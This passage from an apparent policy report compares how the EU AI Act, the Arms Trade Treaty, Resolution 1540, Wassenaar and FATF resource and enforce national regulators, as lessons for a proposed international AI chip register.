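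The choice made wide participation possible. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so American negotiators wanted to limit the treaty to public-sector uses. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility in how the treaty applied to companies. EU governments could accept this because their own companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to make the treaty less effective.

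A chip treaty could not offer the same choice, because companies own most of the chips. If a state could declare that it would take "other appropriate measures" towards its cloud providers, it could leave those companies off the register.

#### National security

The convention does not require a state to apply its rules to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. Research on AI systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. Chip rules with the same exemptions would exclude military clusters and many of the large training runs that governments most want to know about.

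The existing convention could not easily serve as the legal basis for a chip register either. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, and the ownership and sale of hardware are mostly economic and market matters.

#### Ratifications

The convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications were therefore needed, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not one. Until the treaty enters into force, Article 26 binds nobody, and there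 is no record of whether states would fund the bodies it requires.

### The EU AI Act's national authorities

The AI Act is EU legislation, and the European Commission can take member states to court for breaching it, so governments have more reason to comply with it than with most treaties. The Act splits enforcement between the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5, and national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems. Each country needs at least one market surveillance authority to check systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority to approve the organisations that test high-risk systems.

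The resourcing clause is the most detailed of the four. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and adequate infrastructure. The authorities need enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law. Governments must reassess these needs every year. By 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, they must also report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which may make recommendations.

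#### How many were on time

Member states also had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their choice of authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of official documents.

The Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had named one or were still working on proposals, and six had named none. Of the nine, Finland, Italy and Slovenia completed their designations with laws that took effect after August 2025, so at most six of the 27 countries met the deadline in full.

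*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) counted eight national contact points in March on the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Three of the eight were listed as still awaiting a final national decision. The list omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counted as complete. If a chip treaty required states to tell its secretariat which authorities they had designated, the secretariat would need to check national law as well as the notifications it received.

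The delays were mostly political and administrative. According to the survey, the causes included arguments in France over which authority should get which powers, a slow parliament in Luxembourg and an early election in Germany. These are wealthy countries with experienced civil services, so lack of capacity cannot explain much of the delay. States did far better at naming the authorities that protect fundamental rights, which all 27 had done by June 2026. They only had to list bodies that already did such work, whereas the other authorities needed new powers.

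The number of authorities had grown by September, and *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies with duties under the Act in 30 countries, the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two-thirds of the countries had divided the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecommunications and data protection. This is quicker than setting up a new agency but makes it harder to tell how many people work on AI, since a telecoms regulator with 300 employees may have assigned two of them to it.

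Public sources contain much less information about the national bodies' staffing than about their names. Cabas Arráiz's mapping gives no staff numbers, and Article 70 does not require the Commission or governments to publish the reports on resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that shortages of staff and money have hampered enforcement of the Act. The only figure it gives is about 40 people in the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which is not a national body.

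The EU's experience is discouraging for a chip treaty. Most governments were late in naming an authority, even though that is about the easiest duty to check and the Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to do it. A duty to employ enough competent people would be harder to check and, under most treaties, much harder to enforce.

### Treasury grants, fees and aid

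None of these four instruments specifies where a state must find the money for its national body. The main options are general taxation, fees on the companies the body supervises, and help from abroad.

#### Treasury grants

A national treasury grant is the simplest arrangement. For torture prevention it is the only sensible one, since no government would charge prisoners for inspections. A grant also lets a regulator start work before there is anyone to charge. But the regulator then has to compete for money with schools and hospitals every year, and a government that finds it annoying can cut its budget without changing any law. The UN Subcommittee recommends a separate budget line, which makes such cuts visible.

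#### Fees on licence holders

Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2024, fees covered more than four-fifths of its budget of about $944 million. The annual fee for each operating reactor was more than $5 million, or roughly $500 million in total for 94 reactors. The NRC also charged a little over $300 an hour for work on individual companies' applications and inspections.

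Fees, unlike fines, still raise money when companies obey the rules. They also grow with the industry, so a cloud company that doubles its stock of chips pays for some of the extra inspections.

A regulator funded by fees can still depend on politicians. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. Fees also create a problem when an industry shrinks, because the remaining plants must cover costs that do not fall with the number of reactors. In response, Congress passed a law in 2019 that capped the annual fee for reactors, with adjustments for inflation.

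For chips, the main worry is that five companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so fees based on capacity would make a few firms pay for most of their own supervision. They could then threaten to move their chips abroad if the regulator became too strict. Setting the fee by law would help, as it does for the NRC, because the companies could not bargain over each year's payment. A minimum fee agreed in the treaty would help more, because it would stop countries from competing to charge less.

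A fee for each registered chip also gives owners a small reason to hide some. At $10 a chip, a company that hid 10,000 chips would save $100,000 a year. Those chips would have cost about $400 million, so the saving is unlikely to influence anyone who is not already cheating.

Fees work less well in countries with few chips. If an inspector costs $50,000 a year, that is 25 cents a chip in a country with 200,000 chips but $250 a chip in a country with 200, or about 0.6% of the price of a $40,000 chip every year. A useful office would need several people. Owners could also avoid the fee by renting computing power from a neighbouring country. Such states would need a treasury grant, a shared regional office or aid.

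#### International aid

The torture protocol set up a Special Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions. The fund helps states carry out the Subcommittee's recommendations after a visit and pays for education programmes run by the national bodies. It does not cover the national bodies' ordinary running costs, such as petrol for their visits.

Donors often prefer projects of this kind because they end on a known date, but a chip regulator needs staff every year, since companies keep buying, selling and scrapping chips. Aid would be most useful for startup costs such as software and initial training, while a fee or grant pays the salaries. Countries that want chips tracked abroad might reasonably pay more, because they get much of the benefit, but the UN's cash shortage shows the danger of depending on them.

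### Whether anyone can judge "adequate"

A critic could say that governments can define "adequate" and "necessary" resources however they like, which is also the weakness of Jones's proposal. GANHRI's guidance partly supports this criticism, because it says adequate funding should "to a reasonable degree" ensure the gradual improvement of an institution's work. That would allow almost any budget that was not falling.

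A fixed number of inspectors would not suit every state, since twenty would be too many for Iceland and too few for the United States. Drafters can instead make a general word like "adequate" more specific by stating what the regulator must do and how others can check its resources. The four instruments do this to different degrees.

| Instrument | What the state must provide | Who examines it | What can follow |
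|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Adequate authority, competence, money and staff | Other parties, in confidence | Discussion; a summary that all parties approve |
| Torture protocol | Necessary resources | Independent experts who visit | Recommendations; publication if the state does not cooperate |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Necessary powers, expertise and resources | Other parties, through periodic reports | Discussion and negotiation, once in force |
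| EU AI Act | Adequate technical, financial and human resources, and infrastructure | The Commission and a board of member states | Recommendations; infringement proceedings |

Staffing ratios are the most direct method. The inspection programme that CNAS costed would have 33 staff for 30,000 chip checks a year, or about 900 checks each. If a treaty required a country to make 6,900 random checks a year, its regulator would need about eight people for that job alone, so two would be too few. The ratio would be rough, because checking chips in a distant data centre takes longer than examining chips that arrive by post, but it would be good enough to identify the most understaffed regulators.

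A staffing ratio measures only the number of staff, not their ability. NISA had paid staff, but it failed because they knew less than the engineers they supervised and its ministry wanted the nuclear plants to run. The AI Act's list of required expertise addresses the gap in knowledge, though a government could still describe a generalist as an expert.

Budget reports allow comparisons between years and between countries. For example, if the number of registered chips triples while a regulator's budget stays the same, the regulator probably needs more money. The reports required every two years under the AI Act are a good model, except that governments assess themselves and need not publish the results. Publishing a regulator's total budget and staff numbers would reveal nothing about where chips are, so secrecy is hard to justify.

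External reviewers can judge things the figures don't measure, such as whether inspectors challenge a company's account of its missing chips. They can also be wrong, as the 2007 team was about NISA. Reviewers for a chip treaty should probably test the regulator's work as well as interview its managers. They could pick 100 chips from the register, ask the inspectors to find them, and record how long the search takes and how many chips are missing.

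Such measures make the objection much weaker when a regulator is grossly underfunded. It remains fairly strong in closer cases, where one expert might want 30 inspectors and another 40, and a court would probably defer to the government. That is tolerable, because a regulator with 30 inspectors can do most of the work. It is harder to get a regulator strengthened once everyone agrees that it is too weak. The nuclear convention's parties can only discuss the problem, and the UN Subcommittee can recommend a larger budget to the government that set the small one.

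## The Arms Trade Treaty and Security Council Resolution 1540

If negotiators can't agree on a resourcing clause, they could leave each state to design and fund its own controls. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), in force since December 2014, takes this approach to eight categories of conventional weapons, from warships to small arms. Each party must regulate international transfers of these weapons, including sales by private companies, and must block exports in some cases, such as when it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide.

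The UN Security Council had used a faster method in 2004. In Resolution 1540, it ordered every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups and companies, and no state had to ratify anything first. Export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement are not binding. Comparing the Arms Trade Treaty, Resolution 1540 and these regimes gives some idea of how much a binding duty would add to chip rules.

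### The domestic duties in the Arms Trade Treaty

| Duty | Key words | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Control system and list (Article 5) | "shall establish and maintain a national control system" | How the system works, and which goods to list above a minimum |
| National authorities (Article 5) | "shall designate competent national authorities" | Which bodies, with what powers, staff and budget |
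| Export records (Article 12) | "shall maintain national records" | Whether to record the licences it grants or the weapons that leave |
| Annual report (Article 13) | "shall submit annually" | Which commercial or national security information to withhold |
| Enforcement (Article 14) | "shall take appropriate measures to enforce" | Penalties, inspections and when to prosecute |

The first four duties look like obligations of result. A court could easily check, for example, whether a state has a control list or filed its report by 31 May. The duty to enforce looks like an obligation of conduct, and the word "appropriate" leaves the state a lot of discretion, so the treaty is less strict about enforcement than about lists and reports.

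A chip treaty that copied Article 12 of the Arms Trade Treaty would let exporting states report the sales they licensed instead of the chips they delivered. Suppose a state licensed the sale of 10,000 chips to Malaysia, and 6,000 had arrived by the end of the year. The exporter could correctly report 10,000 and Malaysia 6,000, so nobody could tell from the two reports whether smugglers had taken the other 4,000. Malaysia would not have to record the 6,000 at all, because Article 12 only encourages states to keep records of imports. A chip treaty would need to require both exporters and importers to record actual deliveries.

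The treaty also regulates transfers of weapons, not possession. Its preamble reaffirms each state's right to control weapons exclusively within its own territory, and its rules do not apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad and keeps ownership of them. If a chip treaty had the same exception, a defence ministry could send 10,000 chips to a foreign base without any record of the move.

Article 10 is more useful for chips. It obliges states to regulate brokers, for example by making them register. A registration rule would have made the broker in the Malaysian smuggling case easier to identify or prosecute. The Small Arms Survey's *Arms Trade Treaty Model Law* shows how a state could apply the rule, with an application procedure for brokers, the records they must keep and a schedule of controlled goods. Annexing a similar model law to a chip treaty would help small countries.

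Article 5 contains no resourcing clause. The closest it comes is requiring states to designate authorities "to have an effective and transparent national control system". A government with no licensing officers would struggle to call its system effective, but no treaty body is responsible for judging whether it is. The ATT Secretariat has no inspectors, and it describes its work as receiving and distributing reports, sending reminders, matching offers of help with requests, and organising meetings (ATT Secretariat, 2026).

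### Members and major exporters outside the treaty

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, and 25 more states had signed but not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, is among the 25 and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to join. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India never signed.

Lenient terms therefore did not bring in most of the largest exporters outside Europe, though they may have made membership easier for China. Membership is also low in Asia, which has a quarter of the world's states but only 9% of the treaty's parties (Solmirano 2026, *Status of Participation*). Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of the five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 chip rule, have signed the treaty but not ratified it. A chip treaty with the same membership would leave out the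 United States and much of the region through which smugglers have moved chips.

### Annual reporting since 2015

*Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives two rates for each year, one based on reports received by the first annual conference after the deadline and the other on those received by August 2026.

| Year covered | Reports due | Filed by the first conference | Filed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
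| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% |

The steady decline in the last column is misleading, because governments have had ten years to file their reports for 2015 and only three months for 2025. The column for the first conference allows a fairer comparison. Its rates fell sharply in the first two years and have changed little since, staying between 54% and 64%. Governments have become more secretive, however, withholding 8% of the reports for 2015 from the public and 30% of those for 2025.

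Part of the early fall in the reporting rate came from new members. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) puts the 2024 reporting rate at 68% as of March 2026. The rate was 83% among the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015, which implies that only about half of the later joiners had filed. Many of the newer parties have no established control system.

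#### Whether low reporting means weak enforcement

A state can enforce its arms laws well and still report badly, so a late report seems a poor guide to whether it catches smugglers. Delegates blamed missing reports on staff shortages and poor coordination between ministries. Paraguay described digital systems that trace a weapon from import to final user, but its officials had trouble reconciling customs data with other government records.

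Reports that states never file are more worrying. In early 2025, 60% of parties had filed every annual report they owed, 18% had filed some, and 22% had filed none, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair Report to CSP11* (2025). If a state that has filed none also lacks a control system, weak enforcement is the more likely explanation, because its customs officers have no licensing rules to apply.

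The annual reports cover exports and imports but not inspections, seizures or prosecutions, so a government could file on time every year and never investigate a suspicious licence. The reporting rate is therefore poor evidence about enforcement, though it is reasonable evidence about administration. The 2026 conference asked a working group to discuss "enforcement arrangements" in 2027, which may produce better information.

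For chips, the distinction would matter less. Arms controls operate whether or not a state reports on them, but the international chip register would consist of states' declarations. If 39% of states failed to file, the register would have no entries for chips in those countries. How much this reduced total coverage would depend on which states were missing. Leaving out 40 countries with 200 chips each would omit only 8,000 chips, but a register without the United States would be nearly useless.

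### Unpaid dues and the trust fund

Parties must also help pay for the secretariat and its conferences. Global Affairs Canada calls Canada's annual share a "legally binding obligation of membership" in *Canada's assessed contribution to Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat*, but many states pay late or not at all. Solmirano (2025) reported in *Status of ATT Finances* that 45 states had not paid for 2025 by August of that year. The secretariat had still received about 94% of the money because rich countries owe much more. The 45 states owed an average of about $1,600 each for the year.

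Unpaid dues from all years came to $363,530, or about 30% of one year's contributions. A year later, the parties warned that the arrears put future meetings at risk. Wilton Park's *Financing and institutions* suggests matching the secretariat's tasks to the money available instead of raising everyone's dues.

Few governments are too poor to pay $1,600, so in many cases the likelier problem is that no office is responsible for paying. The ATT Secretariat's *Report on the Work of the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF)* (2026) supports this explanation. Some states that received help from the fund settled their debts after formally designating and funding a national authority. Another paid after a visit from the fund's chair connected the treaty official with the finance ministry.

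The trust fund pays for projects that help states carry out the treaty. Since 2016 it has received $13.7 million from 30 states, about three-fifths of it from Japan, Finland and Germany. By its 2025 round it had approved 119 projects. Of these, 87 were complete, 15 were still running, states had withdrawn 13, and four had stopped early. About two-thirds of the projects were in Africa.

The grants paid for legal drafting, control lists, record-keeping systems, weapons-marking machines, and licensing offices. By the secretariat's count, the projects trained more than 5,000 people, destroyed more than 5,000 weapons, and helped to draft or amend more than 15 laws. Seven recipients later joined the treaty. Recipients rated their projects highly, but they had an interest in pleasing the fund, so the laws and control lists are better evidence of what the projects achieved.

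The benefits lasted best where a project left behind a designated authority or a standing procedure, and worst where they depended on one official staying in post. By its own assessment, one project had only moderate prospects, because the defence ministry would have to pay for fuel, maintenance and staff afterwards. Around half of the recipient states have submitted annual reports or said that they have a control list, so grants have not yet led to routine compliance in the rest.

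A chip fund could expect similar results. The average grant was about $96,000, which is better suited to registry software and written procedures than to salaries. Grant negotiations sometimes lasted six months or more, and some banks blocked payments because the paperwork mentioned "arms trade".

In 2026 the fund received 34 applications from 24 states and provisionally approved 13. Contributions to the fund are falling, and the secretariat says it can no longer support every proposal. Under Article 16, a party "in a position to do so shall provide" help on request, but each government decides whether it is in that position.

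### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council normally deals with particular conflicts, but in *Resolution 1540 (2004)* it set general rules for every country. Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that the Council could make these rules binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace.

States "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons. They must also control related materials and equipment by:

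- accounting for and securing them in production, use, storage and transport
- protecting them physically
- policing borders against smuggling and illegal brokering
- controlling exports, re-exports and end users, with penalties for violations.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so its rules cover a company that sells missile parts on its own initiative as well as a terrorist group. Its requirement that states account for items wherever they are is closer to a chip register than anything in the Arms Trade Treaty.

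The word "appropriate" lets each country fit its laws to its legal system and industry, but "effective" limits that freedom, since a law that nobody applies is hard to call effective. That requirement and the order to "enforce" give other governments a better argument against a country that neglects its own law than Article 14 of the Arms Trade Treaty does. The resolution, however, sets no minimum penalty, number of inspections or budget.

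The Council used weaker verbs for other parts of the resolution. It "calls upon" states to report within six months and to develop control lists where necessary, and it "invites" states with the means to do so to help others. Resolution 1540 therefore only recommends a control list, while the Arms Trade Treaty requires every party to have one.

#### The committee and its matrix

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors how states implement the resolution, with the help of a group of experts. The experts use each state's own reports and public sources to compile a matrix, a standard table that sets the resolution's requirements beside the country's laws and enforcement measures. The committee uses the matrix to find gaps and plan assistance, and does not grade compliance. An entry can show that a country has a penalty for smuggling, but not how often courts impose it.

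By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact point, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The number of reports is impressive, given that the Council only requested them. However, a United Nations statement shows that the total had already reached 185 by March 2022, when Mozambique filed, so none of the remaining eight states reported in the following four years.

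States have done much less to follow up on their first reports. In a 2025 statement published by the United Nations, the committee's chair reported that states had filed 539 first and additional reports since 2004. That is fewer than two additional reports for each state that filed a first one, and only two states had sent additional information in the latest reporting period. According to a United Nations meeting summary from the same year, 48 states had voluntary national action plans, and 24 states had made 33 requests for assistance.

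The committee is also short of experts, with only six of nine posts filled in March 2026. It had no chair at the time because the Council was still negotiating the year's appointments. The committee must approve the experts' proposals, and a single objection can block them. One member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The United States wants looser supervision of the experts, while Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction.

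Some useful work continues. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), reported that the committee recently published its first voluntary technical guide to national export controls. The guide took more than 20 years to produce. A full review of the resolution is due by December 2027, after earlier ones in 2009, 2016 and 2022.

#### Whether the Council may legislate for everyone

Unlike a treaty, Resolution 1540 imposed lasting duties on about 190 states without their individual consent, and only the 15 Council members could vote on it. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a small circle negotiated the resolution, which caused unease among other members. At an open meeting six days before the vote, most delegations agreed that the substance was important, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for other states.

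Defenders of Resolution 1540 can reply that every state agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN. Ahlström explains that the Council used a resolution to fill gaps in existing treaties quickly, because amending them would have been slow and politically difficult. The resolution protects states' rights under those treaties and lets each country legislate through its own procedures.

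The reply is fairly convincing about legality but less so about fairness. The five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto any resolution, so the Council cannot impose such duties on them against their will. Other states have no veto and no simple way to repeal a resolution.

This would be an even bigger problem for chips. A resolution could require Malaysia, Iceland and every other UN member to create a chip register on the same day. But the Council would first have to find that uncontrolled AI chips threaten international peace, which would be difficult while governments disagree about the danger. If the United States and China did agree, a resolution would be faster than a treaty, though other governments could fairly complain that the two countries with the most advanced AI had written the rules for everyone else.

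### The Wassenaar Arrangement and matching chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states, including Russia but not China. Its members have no treaty, but they agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as some electronics and machine tools. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. Members also exchange information about some sales and refusals.

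Voluntary lists can be more detailed than a treaty and easier to update. The Arms Trade Treaty's minimum definitions for most weapons refer to descriptions the UN used in 2014. This is tolerable for tanks, but a 2014 definition of AI chips would be useless today. The treaty's parties now want to consider voluntary regimes' lists when they discuss what to control.

Every change to the Wassenaar lists needs consensus, so a single member can block a control aimed partly at itself. Agreement on sensitive technology became much harder after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments that wanted new semiconductor controls therefore adopted them outside the arrangement.

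The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. After talks with Washington, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licence requirements for advanced chip-making machines in 2023. Over the next year or so, Britain, Canada, France, Spain and others added similar controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology to their national lists. BIS introduced similar US controls in September 2024 and waived the licence requirement for many exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls.

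That waiver rewards a government for passing matching rules, without a treaty or a vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It works because a few countries make nearly all the equipment, so a company refused a lithography machine in the Netherlands can't easily buy an equivalent elsewhere. A chip register needs more participants, because companies can own and rent chips in almost any country with a data centre. The matching rules also mostly cover the means of making chips, and don't require anyone to report who owns the finished ones.

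### What binding force added

The clearest benefit of a binding duty is that it sets a public standard. Anyone can count how many parties to the Arms Trade Treaty missed the 31 May reporting deadline, and those parties cannot dismiss questions about it as interference. Wassenaar members do not owe one another a comparable public report. Binding rules should also be harder to abandon than a unilateral offer like the diffusion rule.

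Making a duty legally binding has done much less to get laws passed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already required nearly every UN member to outlaw chemical weapons in private hands when Resolution 1540 obliged all of them to do so in 2004. Yet about a fifth of the Convention's parties have still not reported laws that fully cover its main prohibitions, so a second binding duty was not enough to get all of them to do so.

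The Netherlands, by contrast, makes ASML, one of its most valuable companies, apply for licences to sell advanced machines to China, although no treaty requires the country to do so. It has a capable customs service, its own security concerns and a powerful ally that wants the controls. Most countries with a few hundred AI chips have none of these reasons to spend money on a register, so a binding duty alone would not get them to enforce it.

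## Financial and aviation audits of weak national regulators

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering without a treaty. Governments still change their laws to stay off its public list of countries with weak controls, because foreign banks may treat a listed country as a risk. In aviation, auditors check how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights if that oversight falls short. Countries with weak regulators face consequences under both systems, but not under the Convention on Nuclear Safety or the Arms Trade Treaty.

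### How FATF's standards reach private firms

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 39 members take part voluntarily, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*).

FATF's 40 recommendations set out what governments should require of banks and of other firms that criminals might use, such as law firms and estate agents. A bank must, for example, identify its customers and report suspicious transactions. The government puts these requirements into law, a national supervisor checks the banks, and foreign assessors check the government. A chip system could have the same layers, with cloud companies in place of banks.

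#### Beneficial owners

A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. Under Recommendation 24, which FATF tightened in 2022, a country's authorities must be able to quickly get accurate and up-to-date information about these owners. Companies must hold this information, and a public body must hold it too unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. Many countries count anyone with more than 25% of the shares as a beneficial owner, but someone who controls the company by other means also counts.

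The standard would help with cases like the Malaysian shell company that took delivery of about 2,400 H100s for a buyer in China. If a local resident held the shares on the buyer's behalf, a list of shareholders would show only the resident's name. Recommendation 24 requires such nominees to disclose whom they act for, so the resident would have to name the buyer or lie to the authorities. However, FATF suggests about a month as a reasonable time to update the information, and those chips left Malaysia within weeks. A chip regulator would do better to ask for the owners' names before a large purchase.

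#### Resources and results

FATF also expects governments to give financial supervisors adequate financial, human and technical resources, and enough independence to resist interference. The nuclear convention has similar wording, but FATF tests the requirement more thoroughly because its assessors score laws and results separately. A country gets 40 scores for technical compliance, one for each recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness. One effectiveness score depends on whether supervisors get firms to correct their failings, and another on whether criminals can hide behind companies.

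The two sets of scores can differ widely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But FATF's 2022 review found that only about half of countries had adequate laws on beneficial ownership, and that about one in ten got good results from them. A chip treaty that scored only laws would miss this gap between laws and results, as the OPCW's figures on chemical weapons laws do.

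### From a poor evaluation to the public list

Experts evaluate each country about once a decade. They review its laws, visit the country, and discuss a draft report with the government before FATF or a regional body adopts the final version. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country faced closer review if, for example, it did badly on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations or got the lowest grade for at least six of the 11 outcomes. It then normally had a year to fix its main problems.

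If a country made too little progress, FATF agreed an action plan with its government and put the country on its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. A listed country has committed to fixing its weaknesses within agreed timeframes (FATF's *grey list*, 2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma are on a separate black list. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to require extra checks on business with Burma.

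FATF's grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18 (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

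Monaco's case began with a critical report from a Council of Europe committee in January 2023. FATF put the country on its grey list in June 2024. Monaco's action plan included finishing a hiring programme at the office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, giving judges and prosecutors more resources, and punishing companies that broke the rules on beneficial ownership. By mid-October 2026, FATF had found the plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Monaco left the list about 28 months after joining it.

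Monaco is rich enough to afford the staff easily, but its case is still useful for a chip treaty because FATF turned a general demand for adequate resources into a request for more people in particular offices, and kept Monaco on a public list until FATF was satisfied.

### Evidence on the effects of listing

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listing by FATF significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Morse attributes this to international banks, which move money away from listed countries and so give them a reason to comply. FATF does not order banks to do this for most of the list, so a government cannot end the pressure by lobbying FATF. Local banks in Thailand and the Philippines were among those who pushed for new laws, according to case studies in a later book by Morse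 that Zerden reviewed.

The legal effect is easier to believe than the financial one. Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by around 15%, but the sample had only ten listed countries because data were missing for many others. When other researchers included all 47 countries that FATF listed over a longer period, the fall was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. If they are right, some governments passed laws to avoid a loss that would not have happened.

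*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, found a larger effect. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because many other things affect capital flows, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a statistical technique that drops variables with little predictive value. They ran it once to select predictors of capital inflows and again to select predictors of listing, then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for every variable selected in either run.

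The data covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. FATF had listed 28 of them. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with a GDP of $25 billion a quarter, that is $1.9 billion less in capital inflows each quarter.

The size of this effect is uncertain because periods around a listing made up only 0.7% of the observations, and because the estimate depends on how long a period the researchers count. It is 4.8% of GDP if they include one quarter on each side of the announcement, but 8.2% if they include four.

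*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, estimates a smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million for the same country. The estimate is smaller partly because the paper tries to measure only what the formal listing adds, and banks may start to pull back during the evaluation that precedes it. The paper also found that only 40–70% of the lost inflow returned after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

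These studies suggest that listing probably costs countries some foreign money, though the amount is very uncertain. They do not show that it reduces money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, and note that this leaves out any crime that the rules deter. A chip treaty would be easier to evaluate because inspectors can count chips, unlike laundered money.

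### Criticisms of FATF, and the replies

#### Paper compliance

Governments can pass the laws FATF wants without making banks follow them. According to Nershi (2024), 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments where researchers posed as risky customers, banks often failed to screen them as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

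FATF tries to address this with effectiveness scores, which carry more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. The greater weight should help, but assessors who visit once a decade still depend heavily on what officials show them. Researchers posing as customers found failures that a review of the law would have missed. A chip regulator could likewise have officials pose as buyers and see which sellers ask who really owns the buyer's company.

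#### Costs for poor states

Al-Jarani argues in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* that developing countries cannot afford the system that FATF and the United States have built against terrorist financing. A poor country has to pay for supervisors and may also lose foreign banking services if FATF lists it. Foreign banks sometimes drop all their customers in a risky country because that is cheaper than checking each one, so honest businesses lose banking services because of their government's failings.

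FATF partly accepted this criticism in 2024. It decided to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and not to prioritise the least developed countries for review unless they pose a significant risk. The least developed countries it does review can get up to two years to make progress before it lists them. A chip treaty could similarly start with countries that have many chips.

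#### Unequal treatment

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three jurisdictions from the Global North on FATF's lists: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Two of the three left the lists in October 2026. Rich countries may be listed less often because they have better regulators, although the field experiments give some reason to doubt that.

FATF's defenders can point out that Morse found at least 18 official US allies among the countries it had listed. In 2022 the list included Turkey, a NATO member, and the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that good relations with the United States do not guarantee that a country will avoid being listed.

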